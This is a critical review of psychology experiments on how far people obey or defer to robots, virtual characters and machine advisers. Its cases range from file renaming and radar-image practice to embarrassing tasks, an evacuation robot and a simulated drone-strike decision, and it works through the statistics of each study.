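| Who gave the orders | Stayed 80 minutes | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a lab coat, 2013 | 86% | 12 of 14 |
| Nao, 2013 | 46% | 6 of 13 |
| Nao, autonomous or remote-controlled, 2015 | 44% | 7 of 16 |
| Disc-shaped robot, 2015 | 38% | 3 of 8 |
| Computer server, 2015 | 50% | 4 of 8 |

On this count, 20 of the 45 people who had a machine stayed to the end, and the true rate is probably between 31 and 59 per cent. This estimate is firmer than the one from the 2013 experiment alone, and the results of the second set of Nao sessions are close to those of the first. Of the 14 people who had the man, 12 stayed to the end, a difference significant at about p = 0.01. However, people were not randomly assigned between the man in 2013 and the machines in 2015, and the human baseline still comes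 from only 14 people, who all met the same actor.

The comparison between bodies is far weaker. With eight people per machine, even if half obeyed one machine and all eight obeyed another, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. An experiment this small will not detect any ordinary effect of embodiment. Still, a server with no face or limbs got about as much obedience as the humanoid Nao, which would be surprising if people obeyed the Nao mainly because it looked a little like a person.

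Comparing autonomous and remote-controlled robots helps test whether people obey a robot because they think a person is behind its orders. If they do, a robot openly operated by a person should get more obedience than one acting alone. The groups were again too small to tell, but participants protested less when they believed the robot was autonomous, possibly because arguing makes more sense when a person is listening. Protests against the server tended to go furthest, even though half of its participants stayed.

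Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people perceive in a robot than on its body or autonomy. This is plausible, but such a correlation could also arise because obeying a robot leads people to see it as an authority. Someone who has just spent 80 minutes renaming files on a robot's orders has a motive to believe that it had some authority.

A later experiment by Chang and colleagues also complicates the suggestion. They showed 942 people online videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, and asked them to carry out its requests. In one version, the robot held open-ended conversations, answered after irregular delays, moved at uneven speeds and seemed to notice people without looking at them. Viewers of this version complied with more requests but rated the robot as having less authority. Following a request from a video takes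 little effort, so the result may not apply to 80 minutes of tedious file renaming.

### The Polish version

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, who also ran the Polish shock study, used the file task in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025). They randomly assigned people to a human experimenter or to the robot Pepper. In the human's group, 75 per cent obeyed, compared with 63 per cent in the robot's.

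The Polish version had a stricter rule for prods than the Manitoba one, in which the experimenter stepped in when a participant tried to quit. According to SWPS University, a pause of more than ten seconds in the Polish version counted as a sign of reluctance and could lead to a prod. People who were merely resting or daydreaming may have received one.

The 12-point gap is much smaller than Manitoba's 40-point gap. Many things could explain the difference, including Pepper's height, which is about twice the Nao's, the change of country, and the more than ten years between the studies. The difference may also be due to chance, since a true gap of 15 or 20 points would be compatible with the Polish figures and well inside the Manitoba confidence interval.

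In their abstract, Maj and colleagues describe obedience to the robot as "notably lower", but Maj calls it "slightly lower" in the university's account. Neither source gives the number of participants or the statistical significance of the difference in obedience. With two equal groups, a gap between 63 and 75 per cent becomes significant at about 115 people in each. The same laboratory's shock experiments usually had 20 to 40 people per condition. Unless this study was much larger, the difference in obedience could be due to chance.

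The differences in output look larger. Participants took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 seconds under the human, and they renamed 224 files compared with 355.

The 82-second figure may greatly overstate how much the typical participant slowed down under the robot. If everyone had worked for the same time at the average speeds, the robot's group would have finished about 100 files, little more than a quarter as many as the human's group. They actually finished 63 per cent as many. The likeliest explanation is that a few people worked extremely slowly or took long breaks, which raised the average time far more than it reduced the total.

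Even so, counting the files each person renamed is useful because someone can stay at the desk until the end and still hold back effort, which a count of those who stayed would miss. Similarly, some of Milgram's teachers gave weaker shocks than they were told to when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. People may be more willing to stay when a robot orders them to than to keep working.

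### What boredom can stand in for

A tedious task has one clear advantage over staged shocks because it doesn't require participants to believe in a pretense. The files are real, whoever gives the orders, although some participants may well guess that the experimenter is testing their patience.

Renaming files also takes longer than the short shock procedure, so people have time to reconsider and to try to leave more than once. This makes differences between authorities more likely to show. The gap in Manitoba is therefore some reason to doubt that the robot and the professor in Poland had equal authority.

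In the Polish laboratory, 90 per cent of participants gave another person every shock that a robot ordered, but only 63 per cent obeyed a robot that told them to rename files. Pressing ten switches takes a few minutes and renaming hundreds of files takes much longer, so the percentages measure different amounts of endurance and don't show that people mind boredom more than hurting a stranger. For the same reason, the 46 per cent in Manitoba is not an estimate of how many people would harm someone on a robot's orders.

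Obedience can mean doing something one would rather not do or doing something one thinks is wrong, and renaming files tests only the first. A participant who continues wastes only his own time, and he can agree to that. In the shock experiments, another person seems to be hurt, and his protests give the participant a moral reason to stop.

Because renaming files is boring rather than cruel, the robot's disadvantage could be larger or smaller here than in a shock experiment. People might refuse a robot sooner if its orders were cruel as well as tiresome, particularly since it cannot take responsibility for the result. But a bored participant has a personal reason to quit, which grows with every file. Someone giving shocks feels no pain from pressing the next switch, and may find it easier to let a machine decide.

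## A robot coach tells military cadets to keep searching for targets

In the Manitoba study, the man could argue freely with people who wanted to stop, while the robot had a narrower range of replies. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring and colleagues (2021) instead gave human and robot coaches the same few sentences to say. Participants practised finding military vehicles in radar images. Whenever they asked to stop, the coach urged them to go on. Civilians then practised for another 22 minutes on average under a human coach and about 10 under a robot. Cadets at the US Air Force Academy, whose training stresses following orders, continued for 28 minutes under a human and between 8 and 11 under a robot.

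These results are much firmer evidence than Manitoba's that people go along with a human more than with a robot. Their implications for soldiers are less clear, because the robots had no place in the chain of command and asked only for more practice.

### The radar images and the false scores

The images came from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from reflected radio waves. Each showed terrain, buildings and vehicles at low resolution. Participants had to click on four types of hostile vehicle and ignore similar-looking vehicles. An image could contain zero to four targets. When a participant submitted an image, the coach announced how many targets they had found, and the screen marked the correct ones with red circles.

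McKinley, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Acceleration of Image Analyst Training with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, had used a version of this task to test whether a weak electric current through the scalp speeds up learning. Their 27 Air Force volunteers trained for two 90-minute sessions. According to Haring and colleagues, people need several hundred images to master the task.

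The researchers told participants that they would practise until they felt ready and then take a test with a pass mark of 850 points, but there was no test. After every 25 images, the computer showed a score that supposedly combined hits, misses, false alarms and speed in a complicated formula. The researchers had made up the scores, which were always slightly above 850 and came in the same order for everyone.

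The false scores gave people a reason to stop. Without them, anyone struggling with such a hard task might have kept practising whatever the coach said. But the scores did not work equally well for everyone. Participants first asked to stop after about 23 images on average, so some had not yet seen a score.

The experimenter introduced the coach, who was called Alex in every condition, then left the room and secretly watched through a webcam. Participants behaved as if unobserved, and some talked back to the robot in strong language.

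They could press a button at any time to ask to move on to the test. The first four times, the coach answered with a prod adapted from Milgram's. It first politely asked the participant to continue, and the second time it added that the participant's performance could be improved. The third time, it conceded that the performance was adequate. The fourth time, it called the performance sufficient but insisted that it was "absolutely essential that you continue with practice". After each prod, the participant could return to the images or press the button again. The fifth press ended the session.

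Haring and colleagues measured compliance as the time between the first request to stop and the fifth. Someone who first asked to stop after nine minutes, then practised for three more minutes after each of the four prods, would have a compliance time of 12 minutes. Someone who pressed the button five times in a row would have a compliance time of zero. Two people never complied with the coach.

### Sixty civilians

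The civilians came from a university in the American Midwest and received $30 each. After exclusions, 20 had a human coach, 20 had a Nao (the small humanoid robot also used in the Manitoba experiment) and 20 had a Roomba. The Roomba broadly resembled robots that the US military has used, and the researchers added a printed shell and a camera to make it look less like a vacuum cleaner. The human coach was Kelly Satterfield, who co-wrote the paper.

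All three coaches moved little and ignored questions the script did not cover. The robots ran without a hidden operator and used the same synthetic voice.

After first asking to stop, participants practised for another 1,292 seconds on average under the human coach, 574 under the Nao and 588 under the Roomba. They inspected another 86 images under the human, 28 under the Nao and 32 under the Roomba. The difference between the human and each robot is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Based on the published standard errors, participants probably continued for about 7 to 17 minutes longer on average under the human than under the robots.

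The difference may have been even larger. The researchers excluded seven people who had not finished within the hour, and those who kept giving in to their coach were the most likely to run out of time. If most of the seven had the human coach, the published average for her is too low.

Satterfield kept to the same script as the robots, so she can't have won people over with better arguments. She may have had more success because people with a robot coach apparently thought nobody was watching, while those with her knew a person would see them quit. Researchers could test this by having a silent human sit in the room while the robot delivers the prods.

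Half of the participants had their coach beside them, and half saw it on live video from the next room. Participants continued for 936 seconds with the coach in the room and 700 seconds with the coach on video, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.054). It became significant (p = 0.047) when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before asking to stop. The coach's physical presence had no reliable effect on the number of images (p = 0.18).

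Milgram's telephone condition cut full obedience by about two-thirds, while moving the coach to a screen cut extra practice by a quarter. The measures are different, and video also preserves more of the coach's presence than a telephone does because people can still see who is talking.

### Ninety-one cadets and a robot as tall as a man

The Nao and the Roomba are both small, and Haring and colleagues wondered whether people had found them too cute to take seriously. For their second experiment, they added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. They also recruited 94 Air Force cadets, because they thought people from a military culture might be more compliant. They excluded three cadets from the analysis. All the coaches were now in the room, but the procedure was otherwise the same.

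The researchers published part of the cadet data in 2019. They ask anyone who pools studies to use only the 2021 figures, to avoid counting the same cadets twice.

| Coach | Civilians: extra practice | Civilians: extra images | Cadets: extra practice | Cadets: extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 seconds | 86 | 1,656 seconds | 121 |
| Nao | 574 seconds | 28 | 527 seconds | 29 |
| Roomba | 588 seconds | 32 | 685 seconds | 42 |
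| Baxter | not used | not used | 469 seconds | 33 |

Despite Baxter's size, cadets practised for less time under it than under any other coach, although the differences between the robots were not significant. With 21 to 27 people per robot, a small effect of size could have gone unnoticed. But the standard errors suggest that Baxter's true advantage over the Nao, if any, was at most about three minutes, compared with the human's 19-minute advantage over the Nao.

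Robots that looked more human did not get cadets to practise longer either. On a published scale of human-like appearance from 0 to 100, the Nao scores 46, Baxter 27 and the modified Roomba less than 1, yet cadets practised longest for the Roomba. This is better evidence than Manitoba's groups of eight that a robot's body matters little, at least when its voice and behaviour stay the same. Haring and colleagues suspect that behaviour matters more than appearance, so a robot that could answer questions might have kept cadets practising longer.

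Accuracy during the extra practice did not differ significantly between coaches, for either civilians or cadets. In the Polish file-renaming experiment, by contrast, people renamed far fewer files when a robot gave the orders.

Cadets spent longer on each image with the Nao (18.5 seconds) than with the human coach (14.1 seconds). Haring and colleagues mention this as evidence that people worked just as diligently for robots. A simpler explanation is that people get faster with practice. Cadets with the human coach inspected four times as many extra images as those with the Nao, so their average includes many more images from late in the session.

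Personality did little to predict who would obey a robot. Haring and colleagues report that more conscientious civilians practised longer (r = 0.37), but the link was not significant among the cadets. The researchers compared five personality traits with four measures of performance. Two of the 20 correlations were significant, and one would be expected to be significant by chance.

### Were cadets no more compliant than civilians?

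Civilians practised for an average of 581 extra seconds under a robot coach, and cadets for 561. Haring and colleagues conclude that people used to a chain of command appear to be no more compliant with a robot than civilians. They did not compare the two groups statistically because the two experiments differed in design.

In a rough comparison based on the published figures, cadets practised an average of 25 seconds longer than civilians with the Nao and the Roomba, the two robots both groups used. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about two and a half minutes shorter to almost three and a half minutes longer, so the experiments don't rule out cadets being up to a third more compliant with robots than civilians.

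However, two differences between the experiments strengthen the researchers' conclusion. Half of the civilians saw their coach only on a screen, which probably reduced their times, while every cadet had the coach in the room. The researchers also excluded civilians who continued past the hour but report no such exclusions among the cadets. Both differences should have made the cadets look more compliant, yet their times with robots were about the same as the civilians'.

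The comparison between human and robot coaches is harder to interpret in the cadet experiment because the human coach was a woman in her fourth year at the academy and most of the participants were first-years. According to *Cadet Military Education Training streamlines four-class development* (Lundy, 2026), first-years "serve as followers" while fourth-years take command roles. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Roles and Responsibilities* (2014), an instruction that the academy certified as current in 2018, encourages cadet leaders to exercise authority over the cadets in their units and to support discipline.

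A first-year who ignored this coach was therefore ignoring a senior cadet, even if she was outside the first-year's chain of command. This could help explain why cadets kept searching six minutes longer for their human coach than civilians did for theirs, although that difference could also be due to chance. The 18-minute gap between the human and the average robot also combines the effect of being human with the effect of seniority. Using a first-year as the human coach would have made the comparison fairer.

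None of the robots had any rank. Haring and colleagues describe them as having delegated authority because the experimenter had introduced them as coaches, but that authority covered only feedback and encouragement. Military training teaches people to obey those whom the organisation has placed above them, not every machine that offers advice. The experiment didn't test how cadets would treat a robot that an officer had put in charge. A further experiment could do so by having an officer order half of the cadets to follow the robot's instructions and only introduce it to the rest.

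The cadets were also at the start of their careers. They had completed boot camp and initial military training, but their average age was under 19. People who have spent years giving and receiving orders might respond differently.

### What the ten extra minutes measure

Haring and colleagues emphasise that the robots still had considerable influence, because people practised for about ten more minutes, over four prods, after deciding that they had done enough. People with a robot coach typically did a little more after each prod and then asked again to stop. They continued for a little under two and a half minutes per prod on average, or seven to nine images. With the human coach, civilians averaged more than five minutes per prod and cadets nearly seven.

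Some of that time may have been unrelated to the robot's authority. Participants did not know that the fifth press would work, and they may have assumed that the program would not let them move on until they had practised more. If so, a button that failed to respond might also have kept them practising. Neither experiment included a condition without a coach. Haring and colleagues suggest adding one, and another in which the coach is only a voice. A written message asking people to continue would also be a useful comparison.

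Participants also expected a test, which gave them a reason to take the coach's advice. The advice was sensible, because the task takes several hundred images to master and people who had seen 23 still needed practice. Continuing for that reason is deference to the coach's judgement rather than obedience. On the other hand, several participants complained afterwards that their coach's feedback was not very useful. Haring and colleagues think this may have undermined the robots' authority, while ordinary social pressure protected the human coach's.

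The last two prods could help distinguish obedience from deference. In both, the coach admitted that the participant was already good enough, so anyone who continued after them had less reason to think the coach knew better. But Haring and colleagues report only the total time for all four prods, so readers can't tell how much practice followed the last two.

Participants did nothing wrong by continuing. The task looks military, but the coach never told anyone to attack a vehicle, or even which one to mark. Continuing took some of the participants' time and might have improved their chances in the test. Someone who keeps doing a harmless task for ten minutes because a robot tells them to might still refuse to hurt a person on its orders.

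In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, a small pilot study, Camacho, Bolton and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to combat. Five students, five trainees in a university programme for future officers and four serving soldiers decided whether to fire at armed robots and drones in a simulation. A person, a Nao robot or a computer voice gave them directives. The researchers warned participants that the directives could be wrong and told them to use their own judgement.

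The students mostly ignored the directives, while the trainees and soldiers waited to hear them in full before firing. The soldiers preferred to take instructions from the human. Fourteen people are far too few to compare the three sources of directives, and a computer fault mixed up the response times. But the soldiers' behaviour does show that people can hear a directive in full and still act incorrectly. All four soldiers said they had recognised when not to shoot, yet some fired anyway.

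## Robots and virtual characters that order embarrassing or improper acts

The Air Force cadets lost only time by continuing to search radar images. In other experiments, a machine has told people to do things they find embarrassing or wrong, such as insulting someone, tearing a page out of a book or throwing a cup on the floor. Nobody seems to get hurt, but participants have a stronger reason to refuse than boredom.

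In two of these experiments, people obeyed a machine almost exactly as much as they obeyed a human who gave the same orders. Three others had no human comparison. They show that many people will do what a robot tells them, even when it is odd or improper, but not whether people would have obeyed a human more.

### Eighteen tasks from Gloria Smith

In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (2019), Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues recruited 60 women to help evaluate what they described as a new creativity test. Each woman sat alone while an instructor called Gloria Smith gave her up to 18 tasks by video chat. For half the women, Gloria was a realistic animated character who spoke and gestured. For the other half, she was an amateur actor who imitated the character's behaviour.

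To choose the tasks, the researchers had asked 24 people to imagine a stranger giving them 38 orders, and to rate from 1 to 7 how uncomfortable each would make them. Men gave lower ratings than women, so the researchers recruited only women for the main experiment. They arranged the tasks from mildest to worst, except for the last, which had to come as the participant left. The table shows half of the tasks.

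| Position | What Gloria ordered | Women's discomfort rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down rhymes for "tree" | 1.67 |
| 4 | Make a very sad face | 2.75 |
| 6 | Tell a favourite joke | 3.83 |
| 8 | Do the chicken dance | 4.08 |
| 13 | Imitate a monkey | 4.58 |
| 15 | Throw a coffee cup on the floor | 4.83 |
| 16 | Say something really insulting to Gloria | 5.33 |
| 17 | Pick her nose | 5.92 |
| 18 | Secretly pocket a pen on the way out | 4.42 |

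If a woman did not do a task, Gloria asked whether she really didn't want to. If she still did nothing, Gloria rephrased the order in case the woman had misunderstood it. After another refusal, Gloria said goodbye and the session ended. The researchers had told all the women that they could stop at any point without consequences.

The women completed an average of 14.27 tasks for the animated Gloria and 14.43 for the human one. Across both groups, 45 per cent (27 of 60) completed all 18 tasks.

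This is better evidence of equal obedience than the tie in the Polish shock experiment, because the groups were larger and the number of tasks completed gives more information about each participant than whether they reached the end. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 2.8 fewer tasks for the animated Gloria to 2.4 more. She could therefore have obtained somewhat less obedience, but a gap as large as the 40 points in the Manitoba study would very probably have shown up with 30 people per group.

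Schneeberger and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about five times as likely if the instructor made no difference as under their alternative hypothesis, or four times as likely under a different standard assumption. Statisticians would usually call this moderate support for the instructor making no difference.

Of the 33 women who stopped early, ten stopped at the coffee cup, nine at the joke and eight at picking their nose. The joke is a surprising place to stop, because the women in the preliminary survey had rated it less uncomfortable than any of the 12 tasks that followed. Some participants may have been unable to think of a joke. They would still count as having disobeyed a third of the way through, and this kind of noise makes it harder to detect a real difference between the two Glorias.

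At most six women stopped at any of the other 15 tasks, including insulting Gloria. The women in the survey had rated the insult as more uncomfortable than throwing the cup, but throwing the cup could break it and leave somebody else to clean up. People may therefore object more to causing damage than to embarrassing themselves. However, the least willing participants had stopped before Gloria asked for an insult.

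### A human on a screen who barely insists

Both Glorias appeared only on a screen. Schneeberger and colleagues acknowledge that a human on video may have less authority than one in the room, but they argue that physical presence may be less important than Milgram thought, because almost half of the women did everything they were told. The experiment can't show this, because Gloria was never in the room with any of the women. The human Gloria may have lost much of her authority by being out of the room, as Milgram's experimenter did when he gave orders by telephone, and the animated Gloria may have matched only that reduced authority.

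The researchers recorded the actor on video in advance because they doubted that anyone could watch 30 people do the chicken dance and react the same way every time. A hidden operator watched each participant by webcam and started the next clip when she had finished a task. Only a few participants suspected that the chat was not live.

The human Gloria, like the animated one, therefore couldn't argue or respond to a participant's discomfort. This limit alone probably doesn't explain why participants obeyed the two about equally, because the human coaches in the radar experiments were just as limited as the robots and were still obeyed more.

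The tie may have more to do with how little Gloria insisted. In Manitoba and at the Air Force Academy, the human's advantage appeared after participants asked to stop and the human kept urging them to continue. Gloria only checked that a participant meant to refuse and then rephrased the task. Her 18 tasks mainly test whether people obey without being pressed, and a human may have little advantage there. Researchers could test this explanation by adding Milgram's prods to both versions. A conversational AI system could also respond to objections, but no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used one to order people to do something improper.

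The choice of participants may also have made the two groups more alike. Most were first-semester psychology students, and many had probably heard of Milgram. The Polish laboratory excluded such people. Students who guessed that the "creativity test" was really about obedience may have treated it as a game, whichever Gloria they had.

### When the instructor is also the audience

Unlike Milgram's teachers, Gloria's participants had to embarrass themselves in front of the instructor who gave the orders. Replacing a human instructor with a machine could therefore have two opposite effects. The machine might have less authority, but people might also find it easier to embarrass themselves in front of it. If these effects cancelled each other out, people would obey the machine as much as the human even though it had less authority.

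Some evidence supports the second effect. Schneeberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, set up as a health examination, in which participants had to undress and take their temperature with a rectal thermometer. Participants felt significantly more ashamed in front of a humanoid robot than in front of a technical box.

But the women felt about as ashamed with the animated Gloria as with the human one. On a five-point scale, average shame rose from 1.52 before the tasks to 2.44 afterwards. Average shame after the tasks was 2.47 with the animated Gloria and 2.42 with the human one. Average stress after the tasks was 2.23 on a four-point scale in both groups. If the animated Gloria had been much less embarrassing to face, these scores should have differed.

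The women also rated the human Gloria as more attractive and likeable, but did not rate her authority significantly higher. Being more likeable does not seem to have increased obedience to her.

These scores are less conclusive than they look, because every participant sat in front of a webcam and had met a human experimenter a few minutes earlier. Women with the animated Gloria may have felt ashamed because they suspected, correctly, that a person was watching. The researchers could have tested this by convincing half of these women that nobody was watching and that the camera only signalled to the program when they had finished.

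The scores also do not show that obeying itself made the women ashamed, because someone who danced like a chicken without being told to might feel just as embarrassed. Schneeberger and colleagues recognise this and suggest using more neutral tasks.

Several of Gloria's tasks came from a 2017 experiment by Isabelle Menne, in which either a human or a Nao, the small robot from the Manitoba study, gave participants eight orders, such as to tear a page out of a book or pick their nose. According to Schneeberger and colleagues, 77 per cent of participants did everything the human ordered and 76 per cent did everything the robot ordered. They do not say how many people took part, so the one-point gap means little.

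Menne's participants also felt more ashamed after the experiment than before. They took longer to react to the robot's commands than to the human's. The delay could be a sign of reluctance that the number of completed tasks doesn't show, like the slower work under the robot in the Polish file-renaming experiment. But Menne's participants may have needed longer to understand the robot's speech, or to believe that it had told them to pick their nose. Researchers could distinguish reluctance from confusion by including some harmless orders. If people were equally slow to obey those, confusion would be the better explanation.

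### A professor's double and a book in the bin

Rea, Sciutti and Sandini (2018), in *Will People Morally Crack under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?*, tested requests that were morally controversial, rather than merely embarrassing like dancing like a chicken. They used a geminoid, a robot built to look like a particular living person, modeled on the well-known Japanese professor Hiroshi Ishiguro. Participants had to assess how well the robot could teach. It made 14 requests, each more morally difficult than the last. If a participant did not comply, the robot repeated the request more insistently.

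Most participants recognised the requests as socially inappropriate and hesitated, but still obeyed. This is closer to what Milgram studied than most of Gloria's tasks are, because people did something they thought improper. Rea and colleagues conclude that a robot's authority can lead people to do things they would usually consider inappropriate.

However, the researchers counted both agreeing to act and starting to act as positive reactions. Someone who said yes to end an awkward moment may not have intended to go through with it. A stricter measure would count only completed acts.

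The experiment also can't separate the robot's authority from that of the man it resembled. Participants may have obeyed because the robot looked like a famous professor, or because they assumed that he or his colleagues had approved its requests. If Ishiguro had made the same 14 requests himself, the researchers could have compared his authority with the robot's. They could also have used a robot modelled on an unknown person to test how much his fame mattered.

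People may also treat an improper order as permission. Taking a pen from a laboratory is normally theft, but Gloria was running the session, so participants could assume she was allowed to give the pen away. They could assume the same about a page in a book the researchers had supplied. A harder test would have a machine tell people to take or damage something that clearly belonged to an outsider, such as a coat another participant had left behind.

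A 2011 experiment used a similar act to study physical presence. Participants worked with a humanoid robot on simple tasks that involved moving books. The robot also made the unusual request that they throw a book into a bin. Some participants were in the same room as the robot, while others saw it on live video.

People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether it was in the room or on video. But they were more likely to throw the book away when the robot was in the room, and they kept a greater distance from it. Those watching on video might have had trouble seeing what the robot was pointing at, so the researchers tested another version of the video with three-dimensional information that made its gestures clearer. People were still more likely to comply with the unusual request when the robot was in the room.

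This result makes the tie between the two Glorias harder to interpret. If physical presence matters most when a request is strange, putting both instructors on a screen may have removed much of a human's usual advantage. The book experiment can't confirm this, because it only compared a robot in the room with the same robot on video, and physical presence might help a person more or less than it helps a robot. Throwing the book away was also compliance rather than obedience, because the robot was a partner and not a superior.

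### A robot guard at an exit

Siddharth Agrawal and Mary-Anne Williams, of the University of Technology Sydney, ran their study outside the laboratory so that people would not attribute a researcher's authority to the robot. They placed a PR2, a robot with two movable arms, in front of a main exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. It stopped ordinary visitors as they left.

The robot told people that the exit was closed and that they should use another one about 30 metres away. It stood in front of the door and the button that opened it, but left people enough room to walk around. In a preliminary version, the robot spoke in a low voice, followed people with its gaze and held a sign saying the exit was closed. In the main version, it had no sign, but if someone kept approaching, it rose higher and spread its arms. It opened them faster when the person approached faster.

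Of the 37 people who met the robot with the sign, 29 (78 per cent) used the other exit, compared with 29 of the 48 (60 per cent) who met the robot that could spread its arms. People rated the robot that could spread its arms as more aggressive (an average of 2.35 out of 5, compared with 1.73). Agrawal and Williams concluded that aggression had not increased obedience and that trust was a more likely reason for it.

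The figures only weakly support this conclusion. The difference between 78 and 60 per cent could be due to chance (p is about 0.08). The more aggressive robot was also the one without a sign, so the missing sign could explain the lower figure just as well.

The ratings have a similar problem. In the main version, people who disobeyed rated the robot as slightly more aggressive than those who obeyed did (2.44 compared with 2.28, a difference far from statistically significant). But the robot spread its arms only when somebody ignored its first instruction, so people who turned around at once would have seen little aggression. Disobedience may therefore have caused the higher ratings.

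Agrawal and Williams also report that obedient people scored higher on a question about how safe they felt (2.92 compared with 2.33, p = 0.06), which they interpret as greater safety and a sign of trust. However, a 5 on the scale was labelled "extremely unsafe". If most people followed that label, the obedient ones felt less safe than the others, which would suggest intimidation instead of trust.

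McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, also misreads the experiment, citing it as showing that people complied more often with the guard when they perceived it as more human-like. Those who obeyed rated it as slightly more human (2.74 compared with 2.55), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

Other research on forceful robots has had mixed results. McClurg cites one finding that people comply more when a robot uses coercive language than when it offers a reward, and another that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them, and may not accept its authority to punish. The guard in Sydney could not penalize the 19 people who disobeyed its more aggressive version.

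The guard's order was also not improper, and following it meant a 30-metre walk. Many people may have believed that the exit was closed, which would be deference to the robot's judgement. These differences make the 60 per cent figure hard to compare with the results for Gloria or the professor's double, even though the setting was more realistic. A human guard giving the same instruction would have provided a comparison, and a sign on an unguarded door would have shown how many people turn back without anyone telling them to.

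## Following a machine's judgement in a fire alarm and a simulated drone strike

Some of the visitors who turned back at the robot guard in Sydney may have been deferring to its judgement rather than obeying it. Other experiments study deference more directly by having a machine guide or advise people who are free to decide for themselves. Many people follow the machine even when they have just seen it fail, or when its advice is random. In the few experiments that included a human adviser, people followed the machine about as often as they followed the human.

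### A robot guide in a fire alarm

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room, so that participants could see how it performed before a staged emergency. The robot led half of the participants there competently. With the others, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles before it found the right one.

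While the participant sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The participant came out and saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave by the door they had come in through, which had an exit sign.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. That group was small, but because all 13 followed the robot, the true rate is probably above 77 per cent. In small follow-up experiments, the robot also performed badly during the emergency itself. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

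The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the alarm, according to *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), a news release from the Georgia Institute of Technology. A less dramatic explanation is that the robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, so people could assume that it was built for fires and that its trouble finding a meeting room had little to do with that job. The way back also led through smoke, which made an unfamiliar exit more attractive.

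The experiment had no human guide and no condition with only an arrow on the wall, so it can't show whether people trusted the robot in particular or would have followed any clear direction. Robinette said in the release, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

### Enemy or ally?

Alan Wagner, who worked on the fire-alarm study, later helped test deference in a task with much higher imagined stakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone, with a robot as their partner.

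At each of 12 destinations, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a tick, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde (~), meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The task tests memory, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble the way a military identifies targets.

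The researchers tried to make participants take the simulation seriously. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told them that enemies who survived would go on to kill civilians, so never firing would not keep anyone safe.

The participant first chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose and rated again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot disagreed on half of the destinations, whatever the right answer was. It had told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants never found out whether their answers or the robot's were right.

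The first experiment used 135 students. About half had a life-size humanoid robot in the room, and the others saw the same robot projected at the same height. The second used 423 American adults online, who each saw one of three machines on screen.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
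| Final answer right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decision went against first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In both experiments, people dropped their own answer after well over half of their disagreements with the machine. They were less willing to drop the answer "ally" than "enemy", which Holbrook and colleagues interpreted as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

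Online participants ended up with worse answers than a coin toss would have given them, even though the robot was right half the time overall. When the robot disagreed with somebody, it could be right only if that person was wrong, and people were wrong on just 35 per cent of their first answers. Anyone who switched at every disagreement would therefore have been right about 35 per cent of the time on those destinations.

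Accuracy fell sharply only for the destinations where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people kept their answers and did about as well as before. Averaged over all 12 destinations, accuracy fell from 72 to about 63 per cent among the students and from 65 to about 53 per cent among the online adults.

### Confidence, appearance and pressure

People mostly switched when they were unsure. Students who changed their answer after a disagreement had rated their confidence at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Switching did not make the students more confident, as their average rating afterwards was 48. The online adults who switched became about four points more confident.

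Agreement had a stronger effect on confidence. In both experiments, people became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. An operator who never changes an answer can therefore still become more certain because of uninformative advice.

The robot's appearance mattered very little. Students switched about as often for the projected robot as for the one standing two metres away. In the online experiment, the reversal rates were 68 per cent for an animated humanoid, 69 per cent for a box with cameras that spoke the same lines, and 65 per cent for the same box answering only in text.

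Holbrook and colleagues conclude that human-like behaviour modestly increased trust, because they found a significant interaction between the type of machine and whether it agreed. That test also includes the destinations where the machine agreed. Each machine disagreed in roughly 850 cases, and among these a gap of three or four points could be due to chance (p is about 0.2 for the humanoid and 0.1 for the talking box, both compared with the silent one).

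The silent box also helps to separate deference from obedience. The talking machines put some pressure on people by repeating their disagreement before the missile decision. They also questioned participants who withdrew after both the participant and the machine had identified enemies, with a line close to one of Milgram's prods. The silent box applied no such pressure, yet people still changed their answers in about two-thirds of disagreements, so most of the effect did not require it.

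Holbrook and colleagues report that people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch. They take this as evidence that people trusted its competence and were not just deferring to authority. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and those who had changed several answers in response to the robot had a reason to rate it as intelligent. Online participants rated the machine's ability at the task at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9.

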